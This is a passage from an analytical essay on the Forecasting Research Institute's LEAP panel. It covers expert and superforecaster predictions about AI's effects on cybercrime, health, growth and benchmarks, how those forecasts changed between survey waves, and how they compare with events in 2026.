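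Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, under rapid progress. Panelists worried about deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalized scam messages. Yet even $70 billion implies growth of about 22% a year, slower than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion under rapid progress.

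The median expert expected cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 under slow AI progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The difference is odd because the survey began in May and the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and progress made after 2026 can't affect that year's losses. Panelists may have reasoned that if AI is going to be superhuman by 2030, it must already be improving quickly and helping criminals. That is a sensible way to answer a conditional question, but it would mean that part of the $6 billion gap reflects what the scenario implies about AI today.

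FRI measured authoritarianism by counting how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies as authoritarian. China and Russia are currently the only two. When FRI specified no scenario, the median expert expected the count to stay at about two through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Experts who expected higher counts argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

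FRI presents the 25% as the chance that two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian. But the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten could also rise if another one joins the list by 2040. The post doesn't give the probability of four or more authoritarian countries outside the rapid scenario, so the 25% doesn't show how much of the danger experts attributed to AI.

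### Wave 10: benefits

A month after asking about risks, FRI asked how much good AI might do. These are the median expert's forecasts for health:

| Quantity | 2023 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel forecast that deaths from the three diseases would fall by about a third under slow AI progress and by 80% under rapid progress, a difference of 1.15 million deaths a year. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered drugs would matter much in the near term, because most of these deaths occur where health systems are weak and poverty is widespread. Several thought AI could help indirectly by making poor countries richer.

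The 1.15 million gap is a judgment about AI's effect, not a measurement. In a randomized drug trial, researchers can attribute a large difference between the groups to the drug. LEAP's panelists instead estimated deaths in two imagined worlds, which may differ in more than AI. Seeing the slow and rapid scenarios side by side may also have made them feel that their answers should differ. The gap is still useful because it shows how much informed people think is at stake, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

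The life expectancy forecasts are less dramatic when compared with past gains. US life expectancy rose by 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the next 77 years, the median expert expected it to rise by six years under slow AI progress and 16 under rapid progress. These figures are for "period" life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if a given year's death rates never changed. Some panelists expected the gains to go mostly to people with high incomes. Others pointed out that life expectancy is already much higher in places such as Monaco and San Marino, so the United States has room to catch up without any new science.

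The median expert expected the economies of advanced countries to grow by 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress, up from about 2% over the past two decades. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 14 years at 5%. The forecast matches the one for the United States in the economics survey four months earlier. Experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

They expected less of a boost in emerging and developing economies. The median expert forecast growth there of about 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but their lead in growth rates would shrink from about 2.4 percentage points to one, so they would catch up more slowly. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the route by which many poor countries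 have moved workers from farms into better-paid jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's post has no growth forecasts for slow progress, so these comparisons are with past growth.

FRI then asked panelists to predict how much money American adults who use chatbots would want, on average, in exchange for giving up AI for a month. Economists sometimes use this kind of question to measure the value of a free or cheap service. The median prediction from both experts and superforecasters was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 for 2030 under rapid progress.

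An average like this can be far from what a typical user would say. If 95 out of 100 users would give up AI for $50 and the other five wanted $8,000 each, the average would be about $450. Panelists said heavy users would dominate the average in this way, though some thought new, casual users would bring it down over time. FRI compares the $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, with experiments from 2019 that valued search engines at $17,530 a year and email at $8,414. It warns that the methods differ. For example, FRI offers people larger sums in its survey, which leaves more room for very high answers.

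Panelists didn't expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The Gallup World Poll asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' medians for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6 whatever the pace of AI progress, and none exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Many panelists noted that the average had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation. Others expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or thought that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose. The average also gives everyone equal weight, and most people live in the developing countries where experts expected rapid progress to add less to growth.

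## How have forecasts moved between waves, and how do they compare with events?

### AI's expected impact by 2040

FRI repeated a LEAP question for the first time in Wave 8, nine months after Wave 1. The question was what level AI would reach on the Technological Richter Scale by the end of 2040.

In Wave 8, the experts' average probabilities were 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That leaves 30% for the lower levels. If 22% of it went to level 7, 6% to level 6 and 2% to level 5 (an invented split), the expected level would be

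0.02 × 5 + 0.06 × 6 + 0.22 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.24 × 9 + 0.11 × 10 = 8.06,

which is the average FRI reports for experts. All three groups' averages rose:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The rise in the experts' forecasts is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far and ended roughly where the experts' had started. The public's forecasts barely moved, so their gap with the experts' grew.

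Most of the experts' shift seems to have been toward level 8, a technology of the century, rather than toward the most extreme outcomes. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts in Wave 1 gave AI a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or higher. In Wave 8, experts gave it a 35% chance. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose much more, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the level most often chosen as most likely changed from level 7 (38% in Wave 1) to level 8 (43% in Wave 8). These shares can exaggerate a change of opinion. For example, if someone moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36%, their most likely level changes, but their expected level rises by only 0.02.

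FRI found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people remember exactly how they split 100% nine months earlier.

Noise probably doesn't explain the rise in the averages, though. 74% of individual changes were within one level, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the changes follow a bell curve. The average change for 200 experts would then have a standard error of 0.9/√200, or about 0.06, and the actual change was more than three times that. For 50 superforecasters, the standard error would be about 0.13, a third of their actual change.

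### Why matched panelists matter

The averages for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 of them who answered in both waves. This invented panel shows what could go wrong without matching:

| Panelist | Expected level, Wave 1 | Expected level, Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Did not answer |
| B | 7 | Did not answer |
| C | 8 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 9 |
| Average of everyone who answered | 7.8 | 8.3 |
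| Average of C, D and E | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The average of all answers rises by half a level because A and B, who were skeptics, left. This is a larger rise than in any real group's average. Nobody changed their mind, so comparing only the answers from C, D and E shows no rise.

Matching panelists across waves leaves out the current views of people who have left. If skeptics drop out because AI news bores them, the remaining panelists may react to that news more strongly than the original panel would have. Murphy and colleagues planned to monitor dropout for this reason. FRI describes the 264 matched panelists as experts and superforecasters only, so the public's small rise could partly reflect a change in who answered.

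### The scenario questions don't match

Waves 1 and 8 both included questions about the rapid scenario. Wave 1's answers are predicted shares of the panel's vote in 2030 and Wave 8's are dates, so the change between them can't be calculated.

A forecast of how the panel will vote can't be converted into a forecast of when AI will match the rapid description. A panelist who expects AI in 2030 to land between the moderate and rapid descriptions might predict that 40% of the panel will call it rapid, because voters have to pick the closest of three options. The same panelist might still think AI won't do everything in the rapid description until 2038. Those answers are consistent, so giving them in different waves wouldn't mean the panelist had changed their mind.

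Properly comparing forecasts between waves requires asking the same question more than once. Murphy and colleagues wrote that FRI intended to repeat its recurring questions, such as the Millennium Prize question, once a year. The posts on Wave 9 and Wave 10 report no repeated questions, so the Richter scale question is the only direct measure of changing opinion in the published results.

### Five forecasts and what happened next

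Forecasts can also be compared with events. The table shows five questions on which there has been relevant news.

| Wave | Question | Median expert | Event | Does it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI, November 2026 | Not without a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute |
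| 4 | What will be the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026? | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey | It sets a minimum of 33% |
| 5 | When will AI beat superforecasters on ForecastBench? | 2030 | Likely parity, July 2026 | Perhaps not, since a tie isn't a win |
| 8 | What will be the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes, May 2026 | No, the deadline is the end of the year |
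| 9 | When will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds? | 2030 | US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No, it came after their release |

### Programming and long tasks

The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the final figure for 2026 will be at least 33%.

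However, a reader who commented on FRI's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, for a total of three. The number of problems solved by any AI model therefore rose from three to five.

Luck can also matter with so few problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one did so. Panelists were forecasting the best score, so they should have allowed for this, but the role of luck makes the jump from 14% to 33% less dramatic than it looks.

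Wave 8's question about long tasks used METR's 80% time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI systems' abilities, times human experts on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

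The forecast was cautious even compared with past progress. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months is growth of about 3.2 times a year. One Wave 1 panelist had read METR's results as implying growth of 4 to 10 times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Growth of 4 times a year would have given about 4 hours by the end of 2026, and growth of 10 times a year about 7.5 hours.

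Panelists also forecast the year the time horizon would reach 8 hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the record were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept growing 3.2-fold a year, it would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027. The experts' two medians are therefore consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026, though each median may reflect a different person's forecast. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the Mythos result showed no sign of one.

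### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. Just over a year earlier, the median expert had put the chance that one of these problems would be solved with AI by the end of 2030 at 20%.

That doesn't make 20% a bad forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but it does count in favor of the panelists who gave higher numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a quarter of experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. When an event happens, it is five-to-one evidence for a forecast of 50% over one of 10%. If the question resolves "yes" for 2030, the Brier penalty will be 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.64 for 20% and 0.81 for 10%.

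Under the rule in the white paper, the question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, credibly reports that AI found a solution or that humans who found one testify to substantial help from AI. To judge whether the help was substantial, FRI would ask five specialists whether the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI, and a majority would have to agree. If the institute issues no credible report by the deadline, the answer is "no".

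The outcome could therefore depend as much on when the institute acknowledges the proof as on the mathematics. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and in the only case so far it took more than seven. If it doesn't acknowledge the proof until then, the 2027 question will resolve "no" and the 2030 question could go either way. If it acknowledges the proof earlier, even the 2027 question could resolve "yes", because the rule doesn't mention a prize. Many panelists with low forecasts had these delays in mind, and they could be right about the question despite being too pessimistic about AI.

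Others gave reasons that now look mistaken. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed incapable of the creative work these problems require. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture. Optimists most often cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. That problem later turned out to be the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so their main argument wasn't about this proof either. At least one optimist did say the Riemann hypothesis was well suited to AI.

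### Has AI beaten the superforecasters?

In its Wave 5 post, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on ForecastBench because their median date for an AI win, 2028, was the earliest. Good Judgment objected to the label because many who gave early dates thought such a win would mean little. It also quoted a superforecaster who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

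ForecastBench has two types of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices, while "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. In its reply to the Wave 5 post, Good Judgment said superforecasters were almost 50% ahead of the nearest AI system in accuracy on market questions.

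That lead had probably disappeared by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Over both types of question, FRI could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, meaning that chance would often produce a gap at least that large between equally good forecasters. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

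A high p-value doesn't prove that AI and superforecasters are equally accurate, since noisy data would produce one even if superforecasters were somewhat better. FRI wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. If the Wave 5 rule requires AI to have the better overall score, parity doesn't satisfy it. By September, FRI was describing the best models more cautiously, as approaching superforecaster accuracy.

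The comparison is also indirect, because superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones. FRI therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. Suppose superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 in 2024 and an AI system scores 0.12 today, where lower is better. If today's questions are harder by 0.03, the AI's adjusted score is 0.09, which is better than the superforecasters' score. If they are harder by only 0.01, its adjusted score is 0.11, which is worse. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know the format and sources of the dataset questions and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

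A contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline because humans and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These professionals aren't the superforecasters in FRI's baseline, but the result makes it harder to attribute the near-tie on ForecastBench to that test's design. I now think a clear AI win by 2028 is likely on either test, which would make the experts' median of 2030 too late.

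### A restriction that didn't count

In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

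The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the question is about restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A similar order shortly before the launch might have counted. Someone following the news without knowing this might have concluded that the experts' forecast was years too late.

The order gave some support to both sides of the panel's debate. Panelists who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough for governments to step in, and the US government did. Those who expected a later one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release, as happened here.

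### Do the experts underestimate AI?

In all five cases, events moved faster than the median expert expected or seemed to be heading that way. But a list drawn up before the deadlines will tend to show underestimates, even if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. A record can only rise, so it can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 by May, but nobody can tell that the forecast was too high until the year is over. Likewise, an event can happen before its forecast date, but nobody can say that it failed to happen until the date has passed.

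The four surprises may also largely share one cause, since better reasoning models probably helped with programming, long tasks, mathematics and forecasting.

Still, there is good evidence that experts underestimate progress on AI tests in particular. Many questions from FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament have passed their deadlines, so errors in both directions have had time to appear. FRI found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, two of which covered mathematics and general knowledge. Together with the LiveCodeBench result, this makes me think LEAP's benchmark forecasts are generally too low.

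LEAP's forecasts for drug sales, electricity and self-driving taxis start with 2027, so it is too early to know whether they share this bias. Raising all of LEAP's forecasts to correct for it would be a mistake. A new AI model can solve a hard programming problem on the day it is released, but a drug must still get through trials and a data center still needs a power connection.

FRI plans to score panelists as questions resolve. When panelists give percentiles, it uses a rule that weights errors by direction. For a percentile q (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), a forecast f and an outcome y, the penalty is

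q × (y − f) if the outcome is above the forecast, and
(1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below.

Suppose the final LiveCodeBench result for 2026 is 33%. A panelist who forecast 8%, 14% and 25% for the three percentiles would get penalties of 6.25, 9.5 and 6, for a total of 21.75. One who forecast 20%, 35% and 60% would get 3.25, 1 and 6.75, for a total of 11. The second panelist does better, despite a 75th percentile far above the result, because their median was close to it.

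Scores like these should eventually show which panelists forecast best, and whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament's 169 participants also forecast climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so its results don't measure skill at forecasting AI alone.

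However, the most accurate short-term forecasters may not be more accurate over the long term. Murphy and colleagues note that in the earlier tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with long-term beliefs. If LEAP finds the same, knowing who predicted GPT-5.2's score won't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to believe. FRI expects a more precise answer as the 2027 and 2030 questions resolve.
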